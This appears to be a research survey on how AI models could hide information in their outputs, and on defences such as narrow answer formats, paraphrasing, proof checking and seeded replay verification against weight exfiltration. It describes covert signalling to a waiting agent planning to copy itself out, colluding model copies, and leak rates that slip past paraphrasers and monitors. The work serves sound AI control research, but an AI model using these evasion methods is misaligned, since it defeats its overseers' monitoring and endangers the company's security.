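Recent measurements of the performance loss mostly concern set formats. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers from ten models with answers in four formats, including JSON, on tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost between 1 and 7 percentage points of accuracy on average when a prompt asked for a format, and between 2 and 9 points when software also blocked any output that broke the format.

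Three of the four commercial models did slightly better on average when the prompt merely asked for a format than when they answered in free form. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did badly when software enforced a format other than JSON. Its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points with enforced XML, because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation. The older GPT-5-nano did not fail in this way on the same XML task, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training had concentrated on JSON.

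For the open-weight models, most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for the format rather than enforcing it. Models recovered most of this loss when they answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second step. This used roughly twice as many tokens as answering directly in the format, but it improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also finds that a format can be harmless for strong models and severely harmful for weak ones. It cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests that other differences between the tests may explain some of the losses in earlier studies.

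These results are encouraging for a company with a capable model, but they do not show that narrow answers have no drawbacks. The formats that Lee and colleagues tested included a free-text field for reasoning, which left most of the room for hidden information. The two-step method also lets the model write a free-form draft, which it can use as a scratchpad even if the company deletes the draft.

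Removing the scratchpad as well could limit the problems a model can solve. Lee and colleagues cite a theoretical result that models restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning text, can solve only a limited class of problems. A company with hard questions may therefore have to allow long reasoning even if it insists on short answers. Accuracy scores also don't measure what readers lose when they get an answer without reasons.

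### Harm from a visible answer

A narrow answer can do harm without containing a hidden signal, as when an assistant recommends the experiment least likely to expose a flaw. A prediction can also change the outcome it describes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may phrase its answer to bring the outcome about. But people who ask about future risks want a warning that leads them to prevent the harm.

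Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the effect with a simulation of 26 fictional companies. If the Oracle publishes a profit forecast, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast makes 7.8 if the Oracle predicts 6, and exactly 10.5 if the Oracle predicts 10.5. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore learn to predict 10.5.

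The proposed remedy is the counterfactual Oracle. On rare occasions, chosen at random, software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. At all other times the Oracle gets no reward, and the system shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule whose average is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of the outcome F. The Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting 6.

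In the simulation, a small neural network trained this way learned to predict the profits of companies whose forecasts stayed hidden, and its error on those forecasts fell to zero. Its published forecasts remained inaccurate because publishing them changed the profits. The design does not limit the length of an answer, so it leaves plenty of room for hidden signals. Like the episodic reward, it also assumes that the Oracle optimizes only for what its designers reward.

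A company that uses a fixed list can choose its questions carefully. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The list also limits the damage from any one bad choice. If the company would be content to run any of the eight experiments on it, a bad recommendation wastes at most one round of computing time.

This protection weakens over many rounds. An assistant could avoid the same revealing experiment every time, making a defensible choice in each round, and the company would never see the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding a randomly drawn project beside the recommended one as a way to score the Oracle. The same method would help here. If the company also runs one of the eight experiments at random in each round, the avoided one will take eight rounds on average to come up. This requires computing time for a second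 experiment in every round.

### A few bits to a waiting receiver

A single bit can be enough to cause harm if the receiver already knows what to do with it. Suppose another AI agent has prepared to copy itself out of the company and needs only a signal that nobody is watching. The answering AI could send that signal by choosing between two harmless experiments. People who draw up a list of safe answers normally consider how each answer would affect an ordinary reader, so none of the answers may look dangerous to them. The Department of Defense's thresholds don't help either, because one bit a day is far below all of them.

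The company has some defences. The receiver, the plan and the convention must all be in place before the answer arrives, so the company can look for each of them. It can restrict who learns the answer and delay acting on it until an urgent signal would be out of date. It can also add randomness. If the assistant names two experiments and the company privately tosses a coin to choose between them, someone who sees only which experiment runs can learn at most two bits instead of three. But the company then runs its second choice half the time, and Lampson's point about noise still applies, since a patient sender can get a longer message through over many rounds.

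A narrow answer does not reliably block a one-bit signal, but it does prevent the assistant from sending a plan along with the signal. With eight options, the assistant can select among at most eight plans that the receiver already has, whereas a memo could contain new instructions. The value of the restriction therefore depends on how well the company controls the other ways a plan could reach the receiver.

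### Long answers and automatic checking

Most of what a company wants from an AI researcher can't be picked from a fixed list of answers. Code, proofs and plans are long, and many of their details could be different without making them worse. Even a proof, which has to be correct, can be written in many ways. An example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

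Five days later, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published versions of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines that prove the same results. The original is more than 220 times as long as the shortest version. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge describing the original code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". A proof checker accepts unnecessary material as long as every step is valid, so passing the check doesn't show whether the extra lines carry a message.

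With automatic checking, people do not have to read the proof to know that it is right. A small program called the kernel verifies the logic, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The checkers also confirmed that the code proved the intended statement. They worked on an inert export of the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. If the company chooses the theorem and keeps the proof inside the checker, people need to receive only the verdict, which carries one bit.

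A verdict is enough for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true. Mathematicians also want to understand the ideas, and Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing an account of them with help from Claude and other AI systems. A draft from 22 November runs to 265 pages. Reading explanations that an AI helped write reopens a wide channel for hidden signals. With software, the company has to run the code to benefit from it, and tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test. Research plans have no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof.

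Christiano proposed a way to obtain a whole proof without letting the AI choose which one. The company asks separate AI copies whether they can find a proof of length one, then of length two, and so on. Each copy gives any proof it finds to the filter, which checks it and reports only yes or no to people. Once the company knows the shortest length, it asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, then works out each remaining digit in the same way. If every copy tries its best, the result is the shortest proof they can find, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short, so no copy has selected it for any other property.

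The simple version takes about two questions per bit. At 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, the 76,000-line proof would need nearly 50 million questions. Christiano also sketches a much faster version. The main weakness is that a copy can hold back a proof it has found, though it cannot falsely claim to have one, because the filter checks for one. If enough copies hold back proofs, they can steer the search towards a proof they prefer, and their one-bit answers together carry a message as long as the proof.

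Christiano's answer was to punish any copy that failed to produce a proof. In a comment on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the copies might coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do in the same position. Another commenter replied that a copy that cares most about avoiding its own punishment would gain nothing by joining in. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Both the objection and the reply depend on what the copies want, and the episodic reward also depends on the AI's motives.

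A company could instead accept a long proof and have a trusted program shorten it, which would remove much of the free choice. However, Sernau and colleagues used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof. If only the untrusted model is capable enough to shorten a proof, it also controls what remains. No checker can confirm that a shortened memo or plan is still right, so the company has to trust that whatever rewrote the text preserved its meaning.

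## Experiments on paraphrasing

The entropy of a text limits how much information it can hide, and a developer can also rewrite the text before anyone else reads it. In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt tested how much hidden information survives this rewriting, and later studies treat their result as the standard case for paraphrasing. They also trained a model to hide reasoning that helped it flatter users, but most of their paper is about paraphrasing as a defence.

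### Encode, rewrite, decode

In each trial, an encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, and has to write a good answer with the bits hidden inside it. A paraphraser then rewrites the answer. A decoder, which knows the question and the hiding method, tries to recover the bits from the new version. Because the bits are random, the decoder can't work them out from the question, so any accuracy above chance must come from the paraphrased text.

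Roger and Greenblatt wrote six hiding schemes by hand rather than training a model to be the encoder. Each scheme was a program that could call a language model any number of times. Two were based on watermarking, which slightly shifts a model's word choices so that software can later recognise its text. The other four relied on instructions to the model. If programs like these hide information at least as well as a model could on its own, the test should not underestimate how much a model could get past the paraphraser.

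Most of the instruction-based encoders used GPT-4, and the paraphraser was the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. This pairing imitates a company that uses an older, trusted model to rewrite the output of a newer one it does not trust.

Roger and Greenblatt drew 256 questions at random from AlpacaEval, a collection of varied, mostly open-ended instructions. They also used 254 mathematics problems from AQUA-RAT, which call for step-by-step working. GPT-4 judged quality by choosing between each answer and a reference answer. For the mathematics problems, it judged how good the working looked and ignored whether the final answer was right, because any paraphraser can copy a final answer.

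They measured answer quality before the rewrite because an encoder that writes poor answers is unrealistic, since training would tend to remove the habit. They also measured it afterwards because a paraphraser that spoils good answers is not much use as a defence.

### From success rates to bits

Roger and Greenblatt recorded how often the decoder recovered the whole message and converted that rate into a capacity, the number of hidden bits that get through per answer. If the message has n bits and the decoder recovers all of them in a fraction f of trials, the capacity is

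C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The receiver starts with n bits of uncertainty. After decoding, its guess is right with probability f. If the guess is wrong, the formula treats the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages as equally likely. The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains, so C is the uncertainty the text removes.

Suppose there are 16 possible messages (four bits) and the decoder is right half the time. Then C = 4 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × log₂ 30, or about 1.05 bits. This is less than half of four because nothing distinguishes the right guesses from the wrong ones. For a decoder that is right one time in 16, which is chance, the formula gives zero.

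The formula counts a failed message as zero bits, even if most of its bits arrived, so it underestimates the true capacity. Roger and Greenblatt also calculated capacity in two other ways and reached the same conclusions.

An average in bits can also hide rare but complete successes. Two of the schemes used 30-bit messages, for which a capacity of two bits corresponds to a success rate of about 8%. The receiver usually gets nothing, but when a message succeeds it gets all 30 bits, enough to specify three dates within a year. A company worried about a single damaging message should therefore look at the success rate as well as the average.

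### What paraphrasing removed

Roger and Greenblatt compared two kinds of paraphrasing. The ordinary paraphraser saw only the answer and was told to change the wording and format but keep all the information. The context-aware paraphraser also saw the question and was told to keep only what was relevant to it, which should remove any signal hidden in irrelevant details. If a memo about the eight experiments mentioned the weather, an ordinary paraphraser would reword that remark, while a context-aware one should leave it out.

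Before paraphrasing, some of the schemes hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost every scheme got fewer than two bits through. Only two got more than one bit through, and these used 30-bit messages and lowered the quality of the answers the most.

The widely quoted figure of three bits per kilobyte comes from these results. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to the mathematics problems averaged 748 bytes, and two bits in an answer of that length come to about 2.7 bits per kilobyte. Roger and Greenblatt say the figure assumes both context-aware paraphrasing and a penalty for abnormal answers.

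Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers more on some tasks than on others. On the mathematics problems, it made very little difference compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. On the open-ended instructions, performance fell by 8% even when the original answers contained no hidden message. A paraphraser can restate the few steps of a mathematical argument, but the value of an open-ended answer often depends partly on its wording. Roger and Greenblatt expect larger losses in poetry, or when a user asks a model to make a text clearer.

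At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite everything GPT-4 wrote added about 5% to the cost. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Someone waiting for one memo would hardly mind the delay, but an agent that has to wait for a rewrite after each of 300 steps would take considerably longer to finish.

### Why three bits per kilobyte is not a ceiling

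Two bits is less than half a percent of the average entropy measured for answers to either set of questions. The experiment showed that six particular schemes could no longer use the rest of the entropy after paraphrasing, not that paraphrasing had destroyed it. A better scheme might still be able to use it.

Even a perfect paraphraser would leave intact any hidden signal carried by the choice of meaning. Denamganaï (2026) also includes this limit in the definition of an ideal paraphraser in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*. Roger and Greenblatt did not measure how much of the entropy in their answers came from the choice of meaning.

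At three bits per kilobyte, the 1,274-byte memo would carry about four hidden bits. But if the company asks the assistant to rank all eight experiments from best to worst, the choice among the 40,320 possible rankings can carry up to 15.3 bits. Any faithful paraphrase will preserve the ranking, so this part of the memo alone can carry nearly four times the estimate for the whole memo.

Roger and Greenblatt also assumed that a company would prepare its paraphraser after it had trained the untrusted model, and could fix any specific weakness the model had learned to exploit. They therefore left out attacks on the paraphraser itself, such as text designed to make it disobey its instructions. This is reasonable if the company does strengthen the paraphraser, but they did not train one to show that this works.

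Denamganaï cites a later experiment on AQUA-RAT in which strategies optimised against paraphrasers still delivered a one-bit message more than 90% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier three-bit figure, because a channel that delivers one bit correctly 90% of the time has a capacity of only about 0.53 bits. But that is enough for a receiver that is only waiting for a signal to act. The three-bit figure is therefore reassuring about long messages, such as a hidden plan, but much less so about short ones.

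### The paraphraser's dilemma

The defence depends on a paraphraser that cannot read the hidden message. A model that understood the message might carry it over into the paraphrase, either because it mistook the message for part of the content or because it was colluding with the sender. The simplest way to avoid this is to use a model too weak to decode the message or collude. But the paraphraser also has to understand the visible content well enough to restate it accurately, and this gets harder as the capability gap between the untrusted model and the trusted paraphraser grows.

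The mathematics problems gave some grounds for optimism, because restating an argument is often easier than producing it. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was given the question and paraphrased GPT-4's working, it kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage. It did worse when it wrote its own working with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so its paraphrases were preserving ideas that it could not have supplied itself. Roger and Greenblatt warn that this may stop being true if the best model in use is far more capable than the best model that is unable to use steganography.

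Anwar and colleagues measured the dilemma more directly in an appendix to their 2026 paper. They trained a model to mark summaries of loan applications with a signal of the applicant's nationality, and to predict from each summary whether the lender would accept the application. The summaries did not state the nationality. The lender's decision depended entirely on nationality in their artificial data, and an applicant's finances alone predicted the decision only about 70% of the time. They tested six kinds of signal: two in the layout, two in the wording and two in the meaning. The model predicted every decision correctly with each of the six before the summaries were paraphrased.

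They then compared a gentle paraphraser, whose instructions stressed keeping every detail, with a harsher one told to disrupt any possible hidden signal.

| | Gentle paraphraser | Harsh paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with layout and wording signals | 50% to 100% | 38% to 74% |
| Accuracy with meaning signals | 100% | 95% to 100% |
| Rewrites that preserved the content | 97% | 84% |

The gentle paraphraser fully removed only one of the six signals. The harsh one disrupted all four signals hidden in layout and wording, but it damaged the content of about one summary in six. It changed an exact sum of $11,457 to "more than $11,000" and a period of 12 years to "a decade and a half". In one case it relabelled a year's expenses as a month's, which made them 12 times too high.

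These errors also biased decisions toward acceptance. Anwar and colleagues gave a separate model 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden signal, before and after the harsh rewrite. Its accuracy on applications that deserved acceptance rose from 71% to 74%, while its accuracy on those that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%. The rewrite had used vaguer language to describe the high expenses and negative cash flow that justified rejection. A paraphraser might similarly soften the figures that count against one of the experiments in a memo, which would bias the company's decisions.

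Anwar and colleagues planted the signals in this experiment by training on explicit examples, and they note that signals which emerge during ordinary training may be less sharply defined and easier to disrupt. There are also more ways to carry a signal in the meaning of a loan summary than in that of mathematical working. The results show that paraphrasing can fail against simple signals, but they do not show how often it would fail against a real model's signals.

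### Penalties for awkward text

A paraphraser works better if the untrusted model has an incentive to write text that is easy to paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt therefore propose that the system already needed to score answers for quality should also give lower scores to answers that look suspicious or would be hard to paraphrase.

The suspicion penalty addresses an imbalance between the decoder and the paraphraser. Suppose an answer contains a 30-bit message in an odd-looking string, and the decoder and the paraphraser each independently detect it 90% of the time. The paraphraser misses the string in 10% of answers, and the decoder finds it in 90% of those, so 9% of messages arrive complete even though the paraphraser catches most of them. By Roger and Greenblatt's rough formula, that is about 2.7 bits per answer.

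As a test of one remedy, GPT-3.5-Turbo rated how suspicious each answer looked, and answers that scored above the middle of the scale were penalised. This ruled out the most blatant high-capacity scheme. However, a version that screened its own answers for signs of suspicious content still transmitted an average of two bits, with no suspicion penalty and only a small loss of quality.

A penalty for text that is hard to rewrite would push the model towards standard choices. The scorer could mark down an answer that uses an obscure example when a textbook one exists, or a program that uses unusual constants instead of those in a common library. It could also enforce stricter coding standards. Like sorting a list alphabetically, these rules leave the model fewer choices, but they also penalise honest answers that are unusual for good reason. Roger and Greenblatt suggested this kind of penalty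 but did not test it.

### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

A company could rewrite only the answers that a detector flags, to save money and avoid damaging innocent ones. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, ran a small pilot to see how much protection this gives up. They hid a message of one to four bits in the wording of each of 104 answers from two small open models, then had a third small model rewrite the answers.

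When the third model rewrote every answer, it prevented complete recovery of 103 of the 104 messages. When it rewrote only those flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms, it prevented complete recovery of just one. The paraphrasing was equally effective in both cases, but the detector flagged very few answers. With a more sensitive detector setting, the model prevented complete recovery of 72 messages but also rewrote 35 of the 104 answers that contained no message.

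Dimgba and Williams tested a second way of hiding messages, and its decoder still produced some output after the rewrite. Of the 946 bits it returned, 469 were correct, about what random guessing would achieve. They caution that a decoder can produce output when no information has leaked, and that some information can leak even when the complete message can't be recovered.

The pilot used small models and simple hiding methods, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger systems. The success of paraphrasing will probably still depend on the detector, because a paraphraser cannot disrupt a message in text it never receives. A company that relies on paraphrasing to block hidden messages should therefore paraphrase every answer, and accept that most of the answers that lose quality will contain no hidden message.

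### The memo and the run

The table below applies a rate of three bits per kilobyte to the assistant that chooses among eight experiments, under the earlier assumption that each of the 300 steps produces 1,000 bytes of text.

| What the receiver sees | Ceiling before paraphrasing | Estimate after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among eight experiments | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One memo of 1,274 bytes | About 783 bits | About 4 bits |
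| The text of a 300-step run | About 184,000 bits | About 900 bits |
| 300 free choices between two actions | 300 bits | 300 bits |

The bare choice can hide at most three bits, but the memo might hide more than the estimated four, because that estimate comes from six schemes that two researchers devised in 2023. If the estimate held, the memo would hide barely more than the bare choice and would also give the company the assistant's reasons, which would be a strong argument for paraphrasing a long answer over asking for a short one.

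The estimate of 900 bits for the run is about 200 times lower than the ceiling, but that many bits could still specify about 100 dates or spell out a short instruction. The estimate also extrapolates further from the evidence than the memo does, because Roger and Greenblatt tested messages that had to fit into one answer. A sender with 300 steps could repeat a message or spread it out, so damage to any one step would matter less.

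If the company only wants to stop a run from carrying hidden messages to outsiders, it can paraphrase the finished text before releasing it. To stop the agent from leaving hidden notes for its own later steps, it must paraphrase each piece of text before the next step reads it. Roger and Greenblatt propose this for long chains of thought, with a paraphraser at several points. Within a step, the agent can still read its own original wording. At the density measured for ordinary answers, 1,000 bytes of text have about 615 bits of entropy, so the agent can store up to that many hidden bits in them for its own use until the company paraphrases the text at the end of the step.

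### Choices and code in a long run

According to Roger and Greenblatt, the main weakness of paraphrasing is that a weaker model cannot safely rewrite major choices or code. They tested general instructions and mathematics, and expected code and scientific papers to be harder.

The company can tolerate this in a memo, because the recommendation is the only major choice that has to survive and a reader who finds a garbled figure can ask about it. An agent, however, makes choices and acts on them throughout its run. Rewriting the record after a command has run does not undo the command's effects, and anyone who can see those effects can still read a signal in them. If a paraphraser rewrites the command before it runs, the paraphraser determines what the agent does.

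Errors in paraphrasing also build up over a run. Anwar and colleagues found that their gentle paraphraser damaged content in 3% of rewrites. At that rate, about nine steps in a run of 300 rewrites would contain a mistake. The harsh paraphraser would damage about 48. These rates come from loan summaries and may differ for steps in a run, and some mistakes would be trivial. But a mistake at step 40 remains in the text that later steps rely on, and one that changes a unit or a threshold could spoil the experiment.

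Paraphrasing only the prose avoids these errors, but the code and commands can then carry as much hidden information as before. Trusted software can standardise them in part, for example by formatting code in a fixed way and renaming variables, but it cannot determine whether the agent had a good reason to try one method before another.

*Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) and *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found that signals in a model's choice of approach survive ordinary paraphrasing. They also found that defences aimed at those choices remove much of the signal, in one case cutting it from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision. Over 300 such decisions, that reduction would lower the total from about 640 bits to 24. To get that benefit, the company would have to find the decisions that matter in each run and let a trusted model influence them, which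 risks losing some of the skill it wanted from the untrusted agent.

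## Experiments on replaying a model's output

Replaying checks whether the model would really have written a given text. It leaves the text unchanged, unlike paraphrasing, which disrupts a hidden message by rewording it. Rinberg and colleagues studied replaying as a defence against an intruder who has taken over an inference server, the computer that runs a model and returns its answers. The intruder tries to steal the model's weights by hiding them, a little at a time, in answers to an accomplice who poses as a customer.

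Model weights are easier to protect than most secrets because the files are very large. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests capping how much data can leave the servers, so that an attacker could not get the weights out. In a summary of their work, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic has adopted upload limits. But they estimate that inference servers now produce about a terabyte of tokens a day, and a company can't easily restrict the text it sends to customers. An intruder who controlled all of that text could send out a one-terabyte model in about a day.

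### Replaying a seeded draw

The software that draws each token uses a series of random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same series.

One common way to make the draw, the Gumbel-Max trick, adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the next word of a memo could be "begin", with a score of 2.0, or "start", with a score of 1.8. If the seed produces random numbers of 0.3 for "begin" and 0.9 for "start", the totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the software must pick "start". Either word would look normal to a reader, but a verifier who has the seed can tell that "begin" doesn't match it. Most of the entropy in a model's text comes from these draws, so very little remains once the seed is fixed.

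In the scheme that Rinberg and colleagues propose, the company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server checks a random sample. The trusted server feeds the prompt and answer through the same model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position, and compares each token with the one the seed prescribes. This is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer again. A mismatch at one token doesn't affect later comparisons, because the model always works from the answer that was actually sent.

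Unlike paraphrasing, replay can also expose signals that an intruder hides in meaning, code or commands. For example, if the intruder changes a recommendation from experiment 5 to experiment 3, the replayed output will not match the recorded one.

### Why honest servers produce mismatches

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. On a busy server, the order of the additions depends on how many requests it is handling at once. The token scores for one customer's request therefore shift slightly with other customers' traffic, and if two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one scores higher.

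Thinking Machines asked a model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, with no random sampling. The model produced 80 different answers across the 1,000 runs. The first 102 tokens were identical in every run. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other eight.

When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The fix also slowed generation, and in a test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) expect verifiers to need some tolerance anyway, because real services run on a mixture of chips and software. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. *MarginGate*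 (2026) reports that between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed when only the number of simultaneous requests varied.

When two tokens are nearly tied, an intruder can hide a signal in the choice between them, because the verifier can't tell a deliberate choice from a rounding difference.

### A limit on what can leak

Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely honest noise is to have produced each token, given the seed, and accept the token only if that likelihood passes a threshold. The number of tokens the verifier would accept at a position limits how many bits that position can carry. They estimate that about 2% of positions have more than one acceptable token. If each of those positions has two acceptable tokens, and so carries one bit, the average across all positions is about 0.02 bits per token. A stricter threshold reduces how much data the intruder can hide but flags more honest tokens.

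They tested the method on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the intruder could leak less than 0.5% of what it could have sent without the check. This would slow the theft of a one-terabyte model at least 200-fold, from about one day to more than 200. By then the company might have found the intruder, or the model might have lost much of its value.

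The comparison is with an intruder who can send any token, which allows about 16 bits per token. Half a percent of that is 0.08 bits. An intruder who already had to write normal-looking prose would start from much less, since Gaure and colleagues measured about 1.15 bits per token in such prose. For that intruder, a drop to 0.08 bits is a slowdown of about 14 times.

The false-alarm rate for this result is also unclear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in their abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. With 500-token answers, the first figure could mean up to five wrongly flagged tokens per answer, while the second would mean about one in every 20 answers.

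The limit may overstate how much information an intruder can send, because it assumes that every acceptable alternative can carry information. But an accomplice might find prompts that produce unusually many near ties, a possibility Rinberg and colleagues leave for future work.

The scheme also needs an honest verifier, complete logs and an intruder who can neither predict which answers the company will check nor influence the seeds. An intruder who could choose the seeds could encode a message in that choice, and every token would still pass. Replay also doesn't cover timing. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that could fill some of these gaps. It would record a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that any later change to the logs could be detected. It would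 also remove signals from the timing and headers of data packets. The researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Adding up evidence across answers

A patient intruder might leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each company to decide how to combine the scores. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a way to combine them.

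Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained a mismatch, depending on the model, so checking only for the presence of one is of little use. The gap between the two leading totals is more informative. Where the totals were closest, honest servers produced a mismatch at roughly 10% to 40% of tokens, but where the gap was widest, they did so at fewer than one in 1,000. The monitor therefore looks for answers with a mismatch at a wide gap, using seven definitions of "wide", and compares their frequency with the rate in answers collected while the company still trusted the server.

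The monitor keeps score with an imaginary stake that starts at 1. Before each answer, it can bet that wide mismatches are now more common than they were on the honest server. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a wide mismatch. With the largest bet the method allows, an answer with a wide mismatch multiplies the stake by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If an intruder's changes raise the rate to 50%, the stake typically passes 200 after about 11 answers.

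The alarm goes off at 200, so an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever triggering it, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for error in the measured honest rate raises this limit to 1 in 100. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the hardware stay similar to those the company used to measure the rate.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested intruders who could see the seed and others who could not. For each case, they built 1,000 sequences of 250 answers by resampling one set of 250. The results therefore show the effect of the order and mix of answers, but not how well the method would work in a new deployment.

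| Model | Honest tokens that mismatched | Leak without the seed (bits per token) | Median answers before alarm | Highest leak tested with the seed (bits per token) | Sequences caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.10 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.18 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.16 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.12 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

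The monitor caught every intruder who lacked the seed and raised no alarms on honest traffic. An intruder with the seed can make changes only where honest noise would explain them. Against such an intruder, the monitor did well only on the two models with fewer honest mismatches, and even on those it missed slower leaks. For Qwen3-32B, it caught all the sequences that leaked 0.026 bits per token but only 6% of those that leaked 0.010.

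Watching for longer might not help with the two noisier models. Under the square-root law, a longer record helps a monitor, but this monitor gains evidence only when wide mismatches exceed the rate it allows for honest traffic. A company could remove much of the noise that hides the intruder by accepting slower servers whose calculations repeat exactly.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method would class as dangerous. The rule flagged nearly every honest sequence and missed every leak by an intruder who lacked the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using their scores this way, but the result shows that a low limit on leakage does not by itself provide a usable alarm.

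### Keys and model weights

The monitor never detected the leak of 0.0304 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Whether a leak this slow matters depends on the size of the secret.

| Secret | Size | Tokens needed at 0.0304 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a surprise audit | 8.5 bits | About 280 |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | About 8,400 |
| One-terabyte model | 8 trillion bits | About 260 trillion |

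At four bytes per token, a terabyte of text a day is about 250 billion tokens. Sending the weights would take nearly three years, even if every answer to every customer carried part of them. Sending the key would take only about 30 answers of the average length in the test, so the 250 answers that were monitored could have carried eight such keys.

An alarm can also come too late. If the leaking answers were as long as the honest ones, intruders without the seed could have sent about 130 to 740 bits by the median time of the alarm, depending on the model. On three of the four models, that is enough to send a 256-bit key.

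Limits on bandwidth therefore protect bulk data far better than small secrets. The thresholds in older security standards have the same weakness. A small secret can also unlock bulk data. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an intruder who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights only needs to smuggle out the key.

These rates also apply to the assistant that chooses among eight experiments, if an intruder controls its server. At 0.0304 bits per token, the one-page memo could carry about 10 bits, enough for the date of the audit. The text of the 300-step run could carry about 2,300 bits, or nearly nine keys. If the assistant replies with only a number, the intruder can change it undetected only when two of the numbers are nearly tied, so a short answer can still carry much less hidden information.

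In the leaks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, the accomplice needs the model's probabilities for the leading tokens as well as the text. Some commercial services don't provide those probabilities, which would stop the accomplice from decoding these messages. A slower method could still use the text alone.

### A dishonest server and a dishonest model

In all these experiments, an intruder on the server interferes with the choice of tokens, but the model's weights are the ones the company intended to use. If the model itself is untrusted, the signal may come from the weights. The trusted server then reproduces the signal when it replays the answer with the same weights and seed, so the comparison shows no discrepancy. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme does not defend against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

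Suppose the assistant has learned to recommend experiment 3 when it has seen the audit date and experiment 5 when it has not. If it has seen the date, the replay will recommend experiment 3 too, so the verifier will find no mismatch. Replaying the prompt on a different model that the company trusts would not solve this, because two honest models often choose different words and the verifier would find many mismatches between them.

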